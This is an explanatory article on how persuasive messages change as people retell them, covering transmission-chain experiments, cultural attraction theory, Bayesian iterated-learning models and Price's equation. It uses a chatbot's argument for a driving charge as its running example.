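# How persuasive messages change as people pass them on, and what this means for AI influence

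## What is relayed persuasion, and how is it measured?

Relayed persuasion is the influence a message has on people who hear it from someone else and never see the original. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about traffic, and the chatbot argues that her city should charge drivers to enter the centre. It gives four reasons and a figure from another city. That evening she retells the argument to a friend, who remembers two of the reasons and forgets the figure. The next day the friend tells a colleague that the charge would apparently pay for the buses. Any change in the woman's opinion is a direct effect of the chatbot's message, while any change in the friend's or the colleague's is an indirect effect.

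A relay is one step at which a person or an AI system receives a message and passes it on. The example contains two relays, and both were retellings, in which the speaker used their own words. If the woman had sent her friend a screenshot, that would have been copying.

How much influence the chatbot gains from these retellings depends on three quantities. Fidelity is the share of the original content that a later version reproduces correctly. The friend kept two of the five items, so fidelity has already fallen to 40%. Persuasive force is how much a version changes the attitudes of people who receive it, compared with people who don't. Reach is the number of people who hear any version from another person.

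These can change independently. A retelling without its statistics may persuade just as well if the statistics weren't very persuasive, or if the friend trusts the woman more than she would trust a chatbot. An accurate retelling can fail to persuade. And an argument that keeps all its content and force adds very little to the chatbot's influence if only one user in a hundred repeats it. Much of the experimental research measures only how messages degrade as people pass them on, which doesn't show whether they stop persuading.

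Social scientists took up second-hand influence in the 1940s, when researchers studying the 1940 US presidential election unexpectedly found that other people had influenced most voters more than the mass media had. The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Elihu Katz developed this finding into the "two-step flow", in which ideas pass from radio and print to opinion leaders, whom others look to on a subject, and then to people who follow the media less. Their best-known test covered 718 women in Decatur, Illinois, and appeared as a book in 1955. *Opinion Leadership in Areas of Marketing, Fashion, Public Affairs and Movie Going* recounts how the study examined everyday influence in those four areas and profiled the leaders in each by stage of life, social status and sociability. Reviewing the early studies in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), Katz concluded that they largely supported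 the hypothesis but also refined it considerably. For example, opinion leaders themselves mostly took their views from other people, so ideas may pass through three or four steps instead of two. Researchers still use the idea. In *Cognitive Biases and Communication Strength in Social Networks*, Aarøe and Petersen (2020) ask why some media stories spread widely and change opinion through the two-step flow while others quickly die out.

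### From Bartlett to the modern chain

Surveys of this kind can show who influenced whom, but they rarely record the words people used, so they cannot show how a message changed as people passed it on. To study these changes, researchers use the transmission chain, an experiment in which each participant receives a message only from the previous one and passes on their own version, as in the game of telephone.

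The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method, which he called "serial reproduction", in his 1932 book *Remembering*. He was inspired by an 1897 work by Philippe, according to the documentation for Dallinger's *Bartlett (1932), stories*, an online version of his experiment. Bartlett had been testing individuals, but he writes in the chapter *Experiments on Remembering* (1995 reprint) that the final form of a rumour or story in a group is "the work of many different successive social reactions", and he wanted to see what the changes made by many people add up to. His first participant read a text, such as a Native American folk tale or an account of a sporting event, and later recalled it. The second participant read and recalled the first participant's version, and so on. Mesoudi and Whiten (2008) report in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding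 human cultural evolution* that the texts shrank towards their gist and drifted towards what the English participants already found familiar. Later theorists describe this kind of drift as movement towards a cultural attractor, a form that versions approach when people repeatedly reconstruct them.

Bartlett also used a method called repeated reproduction, in which one person recalls the same text repeatedly over weeks or months. It is easy to confuse with the chain, but it measures how one person's memory changes over time, and no one passes the text on to anyone else. Bergman and Roediger, in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, reran it with tests after 15 minutes, a week and six months.

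A modern chain starts from a seed message, usually a short text. In *From Storytelling to Facebook* (Acerbi, 2022), one seed was a five- or six-sentence report of a disease outbreak with 500 cases at an invented American hospital. The first participant reads the seed and then can no longer see it. Some researchers add a delay or an unrelated task at this point so that people cannot simply hold the wording in mind. For example, the protocol *Does prestige bias influence the recall and transmission of COVID-19-related information?* includes a distraction task between reading and recall. Acerbi's participants went straight to a new screen, where they had to rewrite the story as though retelling it to a friend. The resulting text, including any errors, becomes the next participant's only source.

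Acerbi's chains were three people long, and those in the COVID-19 protocol are four. Acerbi describes three as standard and long enough to show content biases, which are tendencies to notice, remember or pass on some kinds of content more than others, whoever the source is.

A single chain is weak evidence, because one tired or careless reader near the start distorts every later version, so researchers run many chains in parallel from the same seed message. Acerbi ran 120 chains for each of three stories, with 1,080 participants in all. If a detail disappears in most of the chains, the cause is probably the detail itself and how people generally treat it, rather than one reader's lapse.

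Researchers then code the texts by breaking the seed into separate pieces of information and marking which ones each version still contains. Acerbi's lists had nine to eleven items per story, such as the name of the disease, the country and the correct number of cases. Two coders independently marked half the texts and agreed 94% of the time. Their Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement.

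Studies differ in how they decide whether part of a message is still present after a retelling. In *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* (2021), Berl and colleagues transcribed spoken retellings and accepted any wording that preserved the meaning. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019), Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West graded each fact on four levels: captured entirely, captured in essence but with much detail gone, missing, or contradicted. The last level is useful because a summary can keep all the keywords and still reverse the claim.

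Additions are much harder to score than losses. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* describes an attempt to code distortions as well as correct details. A blue windmill might become a blue flowery windmill in one retelling and a blue castle in another, and coders could not agree on what counted as a single deviation. Their agreement stayed below 60%, too low to use. This matters for studying persuasion because a reason that the friend invents, or a "may" that becomes a "will", could do more to convince the colleague than anything the chatbot wrote, yet barely affect a fidelity score.

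### What to compare a chain with

Nearly every chain loses content, so the loss alone is uninformative. Everything depends on the comparison, and different comparisons isolate different causes.

One option is to compare the seed with a second version that differs in only one respect. Acerbi wrote two versions of the hospital story, one in which the likely source of the outbreak was contact with contaminated faeces in the hospital's toilets, and one in which the disease spread when one person touched another. Half the chains started from each version. Because the rest of the text was the same, a difference in how much survived would suggest that the disgusting detail had an effect. The comparison version has to be neutral, though, and Acerbi concedes that this one may not have been, since both versions describe a risk of infection.

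A second problem is that people usually shorten the messages they pass on. A social media post at the end of a chain differs from the scientific paper at its start partly because many people have retold it and partly because a post is shorter. To separate these causes, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues took 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each about 2,000 characters long, and had online workers shorten them in five steps to 1,000, 500, 250, 125 and finally 64 characters. Each worker started from the previous worker's summary. Other workers cut the original abstracts directly to each of those lengths. Both sets of summaries were compressed, but only the first was also relayed, so the difference between them estimates the effect of relaying. Having workers rephrase the text at constant length would have been simpler, but they could have copied the input.

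Neither comparison can measure persuasive force, because that requires some people to receive no message. An early experiment by Jacobs and Campbell, which Mesoudi and Whiten describe, shows why. Groups in a dark room estimated how far a point of light moved. The light was still, but people in the dark see it drift by a few centimetres. Confederates of the experimenters gave greatly exaggerated estimates, and the experimenters then replaced the group's members one at a time. The exaggeration persisted for four or five rounds of replacement after the last confederate left, before estimates returned to the level of groups that had never included a confederate. The experimenters needed those groups to distinguish the inherited exaggeration from the ordinary illusion.

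The same method works for arguments. A researcher can show separate groups of new readers the original, the version relayed once, or the version relayed three times, show another group nothing, and ask everyone the same attitude questions. The difference between readers of the original and readers of the last version measures how much persuasive effect was lost in relaying. The difference between readers of the last version and people who read nothing measures how much remains. A researcher who measured only the first difference could report a steep decline and miss that the last version still persuades, or report no decline for a message that never persuaded anyone.

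### Units of effect

Researchers mostly report those gaps in standard deviations or in percentage points. Suppose people rate the driving charge from 0 to 100. Their answers will be spread out, and the standard deviation measures the spread: it is, roughly, the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. If the standard deviation is 20, and people who heard the argument average 54 while people who heard nothing average 50, the effect is

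(54 − 50) / 20 = 0.2 standard deviations.

Dividing by the spread lets researchers compare a study that used a 100-point scale with one that used a seven-point scale. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile.

Percentage points suit questions with a yes or no answer. If support for the charge is 40% among people who heard nothing and 44% among those who heard the argument, the effect is 4 percentage points. The same difference can be reported as a 10 percent increase, which sounds larger. Percentage points can also measure fidelity. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that chained summaries represented an abstract's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than direct summaries of the same length.

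The same shift in standard deviations can correspond to different changes in percentage points, depending on initial support. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations raises support by about 8 percentage points when half of people start in favour, but by only about 4 when a tenth do.

### Limits and variants

The standard chain is much simpler than the talk between the woman, her friend and the colleague. As *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* describes it, information runs one way, and each participant has a single source. The listener therefore cannot object or ask what the figure was. The partners are usually strangers. Acerbi recruited his participants through an online panel and had them write to an imaginary friend. People also usually get just one attempt, as *Evaluating the relative contributions of copying and reconstruction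 processes* points out, whereas someone with a favourite argument may tell it a dozen times and get better at it.

Stubbersfield (2022), in *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission*, notes that people in a recall-based chain don't choose what they receive or pass on. This is the most serious limit on using such chains to estimate influence, because the experimenter has each person pass the message to exactly one other. Outside the lab, most messages probably stop at the first person, which an ordinary chain can't detect.

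These simplifications bias the results in different directions. Requiring people to retell a message hides how often they would otherwise say nothing. Using a single source probably makes fidelity look worse than it is in a community where several people tell the same story, and strangers may well persuade less than friends do. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, accept that these experiments are unrealistic but reply that an experiment, like a mathematical model, is often useful because it leaves things out. This is a fair defence of using chains to find biases, but a weaker defence of using them to estimate real-world effect sizes.

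Several variants restore some of what the basic chain leaves out. Eriksson and Coultas, in *The advantage of multiple cultural parents in the cultural transmission of stories*, compared chains in which each person received the story twice from one source with chains in which each person received it from two sources, possibly in different versions. More of the story survived with two sources, in both writing and speech. In replacement designs, like the one with the point of light, newcomers join a group that still has older members, and the two can influence each other. Chains can also combine people and AI agents. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) used four-stage chains for planning, writing, reviewing and revising a story, with a person at one stage and AI agents at the others.

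Other researchers divide the relay into phases. In *Corpses, maggots, poodles and rats*, Eriksson and Coultas distinguish choosing to receive a message, encoding it in memory and retrieving it, and choosing to transmit it. In *Serial killers, spiders and cybersex*, Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn tested each phase separately for urban legends. They tested memory with a conventional chain of recall, with 60 participants in all, and used separate rankings to find which headlines people wanted to read further and which stories they would pass on. The memory phase affects a message's fidelity, while the choices to receive and transmit it affect its reach. Testing whether listeners come to believe any of the message requires a measure of their attitudes.

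## What does cultural attraction theory predict about repeated retelling?

Cultural attraction theory is an attempt to explain why retold messages drift in a consistent direction, as Bartlett's stories did. The French social and cognitive scientist Dan Sperber outlined it in his 1996 book *Explaining Culture*. Its main claim is that people reconstruct ideas more than they copy them. Listeners treat a speaker's words as evidence of what the speaker meant, add what they already know, and build their own version. Olivier Morin, who wrote the later book *How Traditions Live and Die*, describes the theory as trying to take individual cognition as seriously as possible.

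How closely people copy depends on what they want. In *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) compare a child learning to tie her shoes, who does best by imitating closely, with an experienced cook, who adapts a new recipe to his own taste from the start. Some things can't be copied. A child can imitate the sound of "dog" but has to infer its meaning from how people use it. People can also repair a message as they reconstruct it, as when a student taking notes corrects the lecturer's spelling mistake.

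Cultural attraction theory predicts that if most listeners change an idea in similar ways, it can stay stable through repeated retelling even though hardly anyone copies it accurately. Random changes would make versions drift further apart with each retelling, but similar changes draw them toward a common form, called an attractor. Claidière and Sperber (2024), in *Cultural Attractors*, give the standard telling of a folktale as an example. Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021), in *Culture without copying or selection*, go further and argue that convergent changes alone can produce and maintain culture.

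The theory's proponents call the causes of convergence "factors of attraction". Some are psychological, such as human colour vision, which makes certain shades stand out as typical reds and so keeps the meaning of "red" similar from speaker to speaker. Others are environmental. In *Motor constraints influence cultural evolution of rhythm*, Miton, Wolf and colleagues (2020) used a transmission chain to test their prediction that different rhythms would evolve depending on how far apart the drums stood and the order in which people had to hit them. For the argument about charging drivers, parents' worries about their children's health might be a psychological factor, and a bus service that everyone complains about might be an environmental one.

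### A simple model of the drift

Suppose a researcher scores versions of the argument for the driving charge from 0 to 10 for how alarming they are. A calm version mentions that traffic slows the buses, while an alarming one warns that fumes are poisoning the city's children. Suppose also that the attractor is at 7, and that each retelling closes a fraction k of the distance to it. Then

gap after t relays = (1 − k)^t × original gap.

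With k = 0.3, 70% of the gap is left after one relay, 49% after two and 17% after five. A version that starts at 2 reaches about 6.2 after five relays, and one that starts at 10 falls to about 7.5. The difference between the two versions shrinks from 8 points to 1.3. Most of the change happens early, so a researcher who looked only at the fourth and fifth retellings might conclude that people pass the message on faithfully.

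One model in *Weak individual preferences stabilize culture* (Acerbi and de Courson, 2025) uses the same rule but adds a random error at each step. The versions then form a bell curve around the attractor instead of settling exactly on it, and the curve is wider when the tendency toward the attractor is weaker. If the random error has a standard deviation of 1 point, the versions eventually have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points when k is 0.3, and 3.2 points when k is 0.05.

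It is also hard to detect in a short chain. With k = 0.05, 86% of the original gap remains after three relays, the length of Acerbi's chains in the hospital experiment. Chains that short could easily fail to reveal a tendency that would reshape a message over thirty retellings.

Some messages have two recognisable versions and few in between. Suppose each retelling turns a calm version into an alarming one with probability 0.2, and an alarming version into a calm one with probability 0.05. The table gives the percentage of versions that are alarming after different numbers of retellings.

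| Relays | All calm at the start | All alarming at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 20% | 95% |
| 2 | 35% | 91% |
| 3 | 46% | 88% |
| 5 | 61% | 85% |
| 10 | 75% | 81% |

Both columns approach 80%. At that point, out of 100 parallel chains, 20 carry a calm version and 4 of those turn alarming at the next relay, while 80 carry an alarming version and 4 of those turn calm. The flows cancel. In general the final share is

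0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05) = 0.8.

Individual chains keep switching, and only the proportions settle down.

The final share of alarming versions depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, and the speed of reaching it depends on their sum. If both probabilities were a tenth as large, 80% of versions would still end up alarming, but fewer than 10% would be alarming after five relays from a calm start. If both were zero, every chain would keep its original version. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, derive these results for learners choosing between two languages.

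### Why chains of Bayesian learners return to their prior

So far the probabilities of switching have been assumptions, but Griffiths and Kalish derive them from how people learn. In their model, each learner starts with a prior, the probability they give each hypothesis before seeing any evidence. The learner then sees data from the previous person, updates those probabilities using Bayes' rule, adopts one hypothesis, and produces new data for the next learner. Learners sample from their beliefs, so someone who ends up thinking a hypothesis is 70% likely adopts it 70% of the time. Psychologists often find that people match probabilities in this way.

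Griffiths and Kalish proved that the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis converges to its prior probability. The original data eventually make no difference. Intuitively, the original message enters the chain once, while the prior affects every learner's inference. The proof is short. Write h for a hypothesis and d for the data a learner sees, and suppose that the chain has already reached the prior. Then the next learner adopts h with probability

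Σ P(h | d) P(d) = Σ P(d | h) P(h) = P(h),

where the sums run over all possible data. The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of all possible data under h add up to 1. So once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there, and standard results about such chains guarantee that it gets there from any start.

The calm and alarming versions fit this model well. If everyone starts out thinking the alarming account is 80% likely to be true, and each speaker's wording matches their own view 95% of the time, calm speakers produce alarmed listeners about 21% of the time and alarmed speakers produce calm listeners about 5% of the time. These probabilities are almost the same as those in the table. If speakers' wording matched their views 99% of the time, the figures would fall to about 5% and 1%. The chain would then change more slowly but still end at the prior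 of 80%.

The proof has several assumptions:

- All learners consider the same hypotheses, have the same prior, and learn and speak in the same way.
- Each learner gets data from one person. This can be the previous person in a chain or a random member of a very large population.
- Learners know how likely a speaker with a given view is to produce given data.
- Learners sample from their beliefs and don't simply adopt the likeliest hypothesis.
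- It is possible to get from any hypothesis to any other, so that chains cannot get permanently stuck.

Several of these assumptions are doubtful for political arguments. Supporters and opponents of a driving charge don't share a prior, and people often hear about an issue from several people. A speaker who exaggerates to win an argument breaks the third assumption, unless listeners discount the exaggeration correctly.

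The sampling assumption matters a great deal. Suppose listeners instead adopt whichever view seems more likely. If wording matches the speaker's view 95% of the time, it always outweighs an 80% prior for the alarming view, so listeners believe what they hear. The only errors come from misleading wording, which is equally common in both directions, so the chain ends up split evenly between the two views. If wording matches less than 80% of the time, listeners ignore it and everyone adopts the alarming view. Griffiths and Kalish likewise found that such learners can exaggerate the prior, and that the outcome depends on how much information passes between them. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* argues more broadly that a weak learning bias may be enough to produce a nearly universal feature of language. A uniform outcome is therefore poor evidence that each person's bias is strong.

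The prior in these models can be innate, but according to the modelling tutorial *Model 16*, it can also represent expectations that people find cognitively attractive or have picked up from their culture. Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of it as the amount of evidence someone needs before adopting a hypothesis. People in two cities with different experiences of traffic could then have different priors, and the same argument would drift towards a different form in each city.

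Experiments provide good evidence of convergence, although mostly on subjects far from politics. In *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* (2013), Xu, Dowman and Griffiths ran 30 chains of 13 people each. Each person saw a few colours labelled with invented words, then used those words to label 330 colours. A sample of their answers became the next person's examples. Chains that began with random labels moved towards systems like those in a survey of 110 languages from non-industrial societies. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* compares a similar convergence in AI systems to these human results.

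### Selection and transformation in one equation

All of these models follow what happens to a version when someone retells it. They leave out how many people retell it. An equation that George Price published in 1970 keeps the two apart. Let z be how alarming a version is, w the number of people who retell it, and Δz the change that each retelling makes. Then

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄,

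where w̄ is the average number of retellings per version. The covariance in the first term is positive when people retell the more alarming versions more often, so this term measures selection. The second term measures transformation, averaged over all the retellings that take place.

Suppose there are two versions of the argument. The calm one scores 2 for alarm, and one person retells it. The alarming one scores 6, and three people retell it. Every retelling lowers the score by 0.5. The average starts at 4. Afterwards there is one version at 1.5 and there are three at 5.5, so the average is

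(1.5 + 5.5 + 5.5 + 5.5) / 4 = 4.5.

The average rose even though every retelling made the message calmer. In Price's equation, w̄ is 2, the covariance is 2, and the average of w Δz is −1, so selection contributes +1 and transformation −0.5.

In a linear chain, each version goes to exactly one new person, so w is 1 for every version and the covariance is zero, whatever people would have preferred to retell. If a researcher started one chain from each version, the scores would go from 2 and 6 to 1.5 and 5.5, and the average would fall from 4 to 3.5. The researcher would have measured transformation correctly but got the direction of change in the population wrong. This design suited Xu and colleagues, who wanted to observe the effect of cognitive biases without selection, but it is a serious problem for anyone trying to predict what a message will look like after a month on social media.

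However, selection only has an effect while the versions differ. If people keep retelling each version descended from the alarming one three times, and each version descended from the calm one once, the average score rises from 4.5 to 4.6 and then falls to about 4.4. By then nearly all the versions descend from the alarming one, so selection can do little to offset the drop in score with each retelling. For the rise to last, people would have to keep producing new, more alarming versions, or the drift towards calm would have to stop.

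### How much room do strong attractors leave for selection?

*On Modeling Cognition and Culture* (Henrich and Boyd, 2002) shows that even if attractors are strong, they need not swamp selection, as Sperber and others had argued they would. The paper's example is belief about the moon, on a scale from 0, where the moon is a conscious being with goals, to 1, where it is a big rock. The two ends are attractors, and beliefs in between are possible but odd, such as thinking that the moon is an agent only on Tuesdays and Thursdays. In the simulation, each learner adopts a belief half as far from the nearest attractor as the belief of the person they learn from. People are also slightly more likely to learn from someone with a higher score. In populations of 200, beliefs quickly gathered at the two ends, and then the slight preference for higher scores gradually moved nearly everyone to 1.

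Strong attractors may therefore determine which versions of a message exist, while weak selection determines which one becomes most common. For example, an argument for the driving charge might have two stable forms, one about children's lungs and one about money for buses. We could know both forms and still be unable to predict which one most people will eventually hear.

Claidière and Sperber (2007), in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, reply that this result depends on treating attraction as deterministic. In Henrich and Boyd's model, a belief near one attractor always moves closer to it, and learners never jump to the other. Sperber originally described attraction as probabilistic, and Claidière and Sperber argue that, if it is, selection and attraction both affect the outcome.

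In the earlier example, 20% of versions end up calm without selection. If people retell calm versions 10% more often than alarming ones, about 26% end up calm, and if they retell them twice as often, about 63% do. Neither selection nor the changes people make when retelling fully determine the result. But if no retelling ever turned one version into the other, even a 10% advantage would eventually make every version calm, as Henrich and Boyd's argument implies. Their conclusion is a good approximation when such switches are rare compared with differences in how often people retell each version. Experiments would have to measure how rare they are for real political arguments.

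Acerbi and de Courson identify another source of the disagreement. Henrich and Boyd's selection always favours the same belief, but much social influence has no fixed direction. For example, people may copy a popular colleague whatever she believes. Acerbi and de Courson modelled this kind of influence alongside a weak, stable preference for one version. They tested influence from the majority and from particular individuals, each with either-or beliefs and with beliefs on a scale. In three of the four cases, the preference determined the outcome, however weak it was. For either-or beliefs, copying certain individuals more than others made this happen faster.

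The exception was conformity on an either-or question, where each person adopts the version held by most of three others. If 5% of those who don't hold the favoured version switch to it at each step, that version settles at about 6% of the population unless it starts above about 44%. If more than 12.5% switch at each step, it takes over from any starting point. A small increase in the preference for a version could therefore cause a sudden change in what a community believes.

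Henrich and Boyd had also used conformity to show that individuals' errors need not accumulate. Suppose learners misread another person's view 20% of the time, but look at ten people and adopt the view that seems most common. If all ten agree, learners adopt the wrong view only about 2% of the time. A group whose members discuss an argument repeatedly could therefore preserve a version that would quickly drift in a linear chain.

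Part of the remaining dispute is about terminology, because Claidière and colleagues define attraction broadly enough to include selection as a special case. In their example, which uses invented numbers for two pronunciations of "data", each use of either pronunciation leads to 5 more of the same kind. Each use of "dar-ta" also leads to 4 uses of "day-ta", while each use of "day-ta" leads to only 0.1 uses of "dar-ta". As a result, "day-ta" ends up with 86% of uses. If uses of one pronunciation almost never led to uses of the other, only each pronunciation's own rate of increase would matter, and the model would reduce to ordinary selection.

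The same psychological fact can also support both accounts. Claidière and Sperber's 2024 article gives the example of a folktale with some versions that are easier to remember. People may choose the most memorable version they have heard (selection), or reshape whichever version they heard into something more memorable (transformation). To tell these apart, a researcher would have to record both the versions each person heard and the version they told.

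### Is "attractor" just another name for the outcome?

Some critics think the theory is circular. If an attractor is simply a form that people transmit often and with little change, saying that a message spread because it was near an attractor explains nothing.

Scott-Phillips, Blancke and Heintz (2018), in *Four misunderstandings about cultural attraction*, agree that attractors explain nothing. They compare an attractor to a centre of gravity or a life expectancy, which are useful summaries with no causal power. The explanation has to come from the factors of attraction, and it requires independent evidence about them. They point out that people used to say "survival of the fittest" explained nothing either, and that biologists answer by explaining why a particular trait helps in a particular environment.

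One of their two main examples is the belief that genetically modified food is dangerous. They suggest it is common because genetic modification conflicts with people's intuitions about the essence and purpose of living things, but acknowledge that this explanation came after the fact. The stronger example is Morin's study of portraits. Psychologists already knew that direct eye contact attracts attention, so he could predict that painters would move towards direct gaze wherever norms about gaze had loosened. He found this trend in both the European Renaissance and Joseon-dynasty Korea, though it was gradual and had exceptions.

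The prediction about portraits was not circular, because it could have failed. But it would be circular to run chains of persuasive messages, see where they end up, and then call that point the attractor. A better test would specify the attractor in advance, for example by asking a separate group which version of the argument seems most natural to them. The researcher would then start chains on either side of it and see whether they converge. Xu and colleagues varied their starting points in a similar way. They used random labels as well as systems that divided colours by hue or by lightness, so that they could tell when the starting point no longer had an effect.

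Researchers also have to decide how much detail to consider when judging whether a message has stayed the same. Scott-Phillips and colleagues note that the villain is a fox in some versions of Little Red Riding Hood and a bear in others, and that whether these are the same story depends on the question being asked. Likewise, a researcher who records only which side the driving-charge argument supports may find it stable even if the reasons it gives have changed beyond recognition.

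### What this means for a persuasive message

If people made only random errors when retelling a message, its versions would grow steadily more different, and nothing would tend to restore a reason that had been dropped. The message would probably keep getting less persuasive, since most random changes to a good argument make it worse.

Attraction theory predicts that messages change quickly at first and then stabilize. Messages that start out different but make roughly the same case should become alike, so the original author's skill should matter less with each retelling. If each retelling closes 30% of the gap between a message and the attractor (k = 0.3), 17% of the difference between a brilliant chatbot's wording and a mediocre one's is left after five retellings. Whether a message becomes more or less persuasive depends on the attractor. A dull message might become more persuasive as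 people reshape it into something vivid, while a careful argument might lose the reasoning that made it convincing.

The Bayesian model gives less reason to expect that a message will change minds after several retellings. Suppose that 80% of a community would take the alarming view of traffic fumes anyway, and that a chatbot argues for the calm view. With the probabilities in the table, only 20% of the first listeners hold the alarming view, a reduction of 60 percentage points. The reduction is 45 points among the second listeners and 19 among the fifth. If the chatbot had argued for the alarming view, people would have passed the message on much more reliably, but support for that view would have risen by only 15 points among the first listeners and 5 among the fifth. In this model, a message may survive retelling well because it mostly matches what people would have believed anyway.

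However, people may never have thought about traffic fumes until someone raised the subject. Claidière and colleagues note that another person's behaviour can trigger something already latent in the observer, as with contagious laughter. If a message works this way, it could have a lasting effect compared with silence, even after its original wording is gone. A comparison between two messages on the same topic could miss this effect.

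Selection favours whatever makes people retell a message, which may not be what makes it persuasive. A frightening or funny version, for example, might spread widely without convincing anyone. If z in Price's equation is persuasive force, selection increases its average only when people retell the more persuasive versions more often.

Still, Henrich and Boyd show that a message could improve even if most retellings made it worse. In their model of how skills accumulate, N learners all imitate the most skilled person. A typical learner falls short of that person by an amount a, but results vary, with a spread b, and a few learners do better by luck. The average change in skill is then

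−a + b(0.577 + ln N).

Five learners are enough for the average to rise when the typical loss is twice the spread, but 84 are needed when the loss is five times the spread. For arguments to become more persuasive this way, many people would have to hear the most persuasive version around and adopt it as their starting point. That could happen on a platform that shows everyone the most successful posts, but not to the woman's colleague, who heard about the driving charge once, from one person.

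## What do people drop, keep and add when they retell a message?

The woman's friend forgot the chatbot's figure from another city and two of its four reasons for the driving charge. According to cultural attraction theory, almost any part of a message can disappear before the message reaches a stable form, so we need experiments to find out what people usually drop first. In several experiments, people dropped what an author would most want them to keep, such as the conclusion and how certain it was.

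### Losing the conclusion

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared summaries passed along a chain with direct summaries of the original. They took their medical abstracts from 16 widely discussed papers on vaccination, breast cancer, heart disease and nutrition. For each abstract, they ran eight chains and collected eight direct summaries at each length, down to 64 characters, for a total of 256 summaries per length. The workers had to convey the most important information, as if telling another person what they had just read, and could not copy and paste.

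The gap of about 25 percentage points they found for conclusions comes from relaying alone. If, for example, 60% of direct summaries and 35% of chained ones stated the conclusion correctly, shortening would account for another 40 points of loss.

Relaying harmed conclusions more than any other kind of fact, even though the conclusion is a paper's main message. Among the facts that 64-character summaries captured in full, conclusions made up 4% in chained summaries and 13% in direct summaries. Facts about the study's participants made up 29% in chained summaries and 14% in direct ones.

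One of the abstracts, for example, reported that coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death than non-drinkers, but a lower risk once the study accounted for smoking and other differences between people. This reversal became harder to follow as workers shortened the text, and the last summary in one chain contradicted the original.

Conclusions may be easily lost or distorted because they depend on the rest of the text. A reader who never sees the sentence about smoking can't tell the direction of the coffee result, or notice that an earlier reader got it wrong. Consistent with this explanation, workers given a chained summary that still included the conclusion were less likely to keep it than workers given the original abstract.

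Key phrases such as "coffee" and "mortality" lasted better than whole facts. The more cuts a phrase had survived, the more likely it was to survive the next one, while whole facts became less likely to survive. People can therefore keep talking about a subject after the claim about it has been lost. The woman's colleague might remember that the driving charge has something to do with buses, but not whether the charge would help them.

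Relaying sometimes improved a summary. When people worked from the best version in the previous round, the one with the most facts fully intact, their summaries were at least as good for most kinds of fact as summaries of the original abstract. A clear 500-character text by another layperson is probably easier to summarise than 2,000 characters of medical jargon. But even a good intermediate version did not prevent losses in the conclusion or the basic description of the treatment. The worst intermediate versions further damaged the summaries that followed.

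Workers who scored well on a quiz about the topic lost fewer facts than low scorers when they summarised the original, but had no significant advantage when they summarised someone else's summary. By then, the facts they could have explained were often missing. Keeping the original's wording seemed to help in later rounds, when summaries with more of its key phrases lost fewer facts at the next step than equally accurate summaries that paraphrased more.

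These workers had the text in front of them and no reason to mislead anyone. People who retell an argument over dinner have to remember it, and they may want to win. But they don't have to halve its length each time, as the workers did.

### Losing the caveats

A conclusion also comes with some degree of certainty, which people lose even more easily. In *Lost in Transmission*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2024) ran experiments with more than 5,000 people. Some listened to short forecasts about house prices in an American city and the revenue of an American retailer, then recorded voice messages to pass them on. Each forecast predicted a rise or a fall, and its speaker sounded either reliable or unreliable. In some versions, the reliable and unreliable speakers differed only in their expressions of confidence, such as "definitely" or "possibly". In others, their credentials, evidence and fluency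 differed too. A separate group heard either an original forecast or a retelling, and judged what it predicted and how reliable it was.

Nearly all the retellings gave the direction of the forecast, but only about a third mentioned its reliability. The gap between judgements of rising and falling forecasts was 34% smaller among people who heard retellings than among people who heard the originals. The gap between judgements of reliable and unreliable forecasts was 91% smaller.

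Reliability apparently doesn't come to mind while people are talking, even when they remember it. When the researchers asked the speakers afterwards, they could judge how reliable the forecast was about as well as people who had just heard the original. They also rated reliability as equally important as direction, and when they could choose which of the two their bonus would depend on, 63% chose reliability. When they were paid equally for both, the loss was still about 30% for direction and 70% for reliability. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made speakers confirm that they had to convey both, and then kept a reminder on the screen while they recorded.

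As a result, retelling makes weak evidence more persuasive relative to strong evidence. People who heard the original forecasts changed their own expectations about half as much for unreliable speakers as for reliable ones, while people who heard retellings changed theirs by the same amount for both. If a chatbot tells the woman that one small study suggests the charge makes buses faster, and she tells her friend only that it does, the friend has no reason to treat the claim as less certain than a well-established finding.

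### Adding opinions

People who retell news stories often replace facts with opinions. Shiri Melumad, Robert Meyer and Yoon Duk Kim studied this in *The Dynamics of Distortion* (2021), which drew on 11,000 participants in 10 experiments, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *From Facts to Fake News*. Participants summarised news stories for others, who then summarised those summaries. With successive retellings, the texts contained fewer facts and more opinion, and their tone became more negative, even when the original story was positive. The researchers measured these changes with automated text analysis and human judges. Software can misread tone and human judges vary widely, but the two methods agreed in the first experiment.

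Grigorian and Ngoh's *Playing the Broken Phone Game* summarises the researchers' explanation, which is that people who think they know more than their audience add their own views to guide it and emphasise negative details to get attention. The effect was strongest when people thought their audience knew much less than they did. Giving people a readable version of the original weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it.

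Melumad, Meyer and Kim told Grigorian and Ngoh that news "invariably becomes more negative through retelling". But in their own experiments, people tended to emphasise the good details about a product when these were more surprising than the bad ones. Retellers may be looking for whatever will surprise their audience, which in much of the news happens to be something bad.

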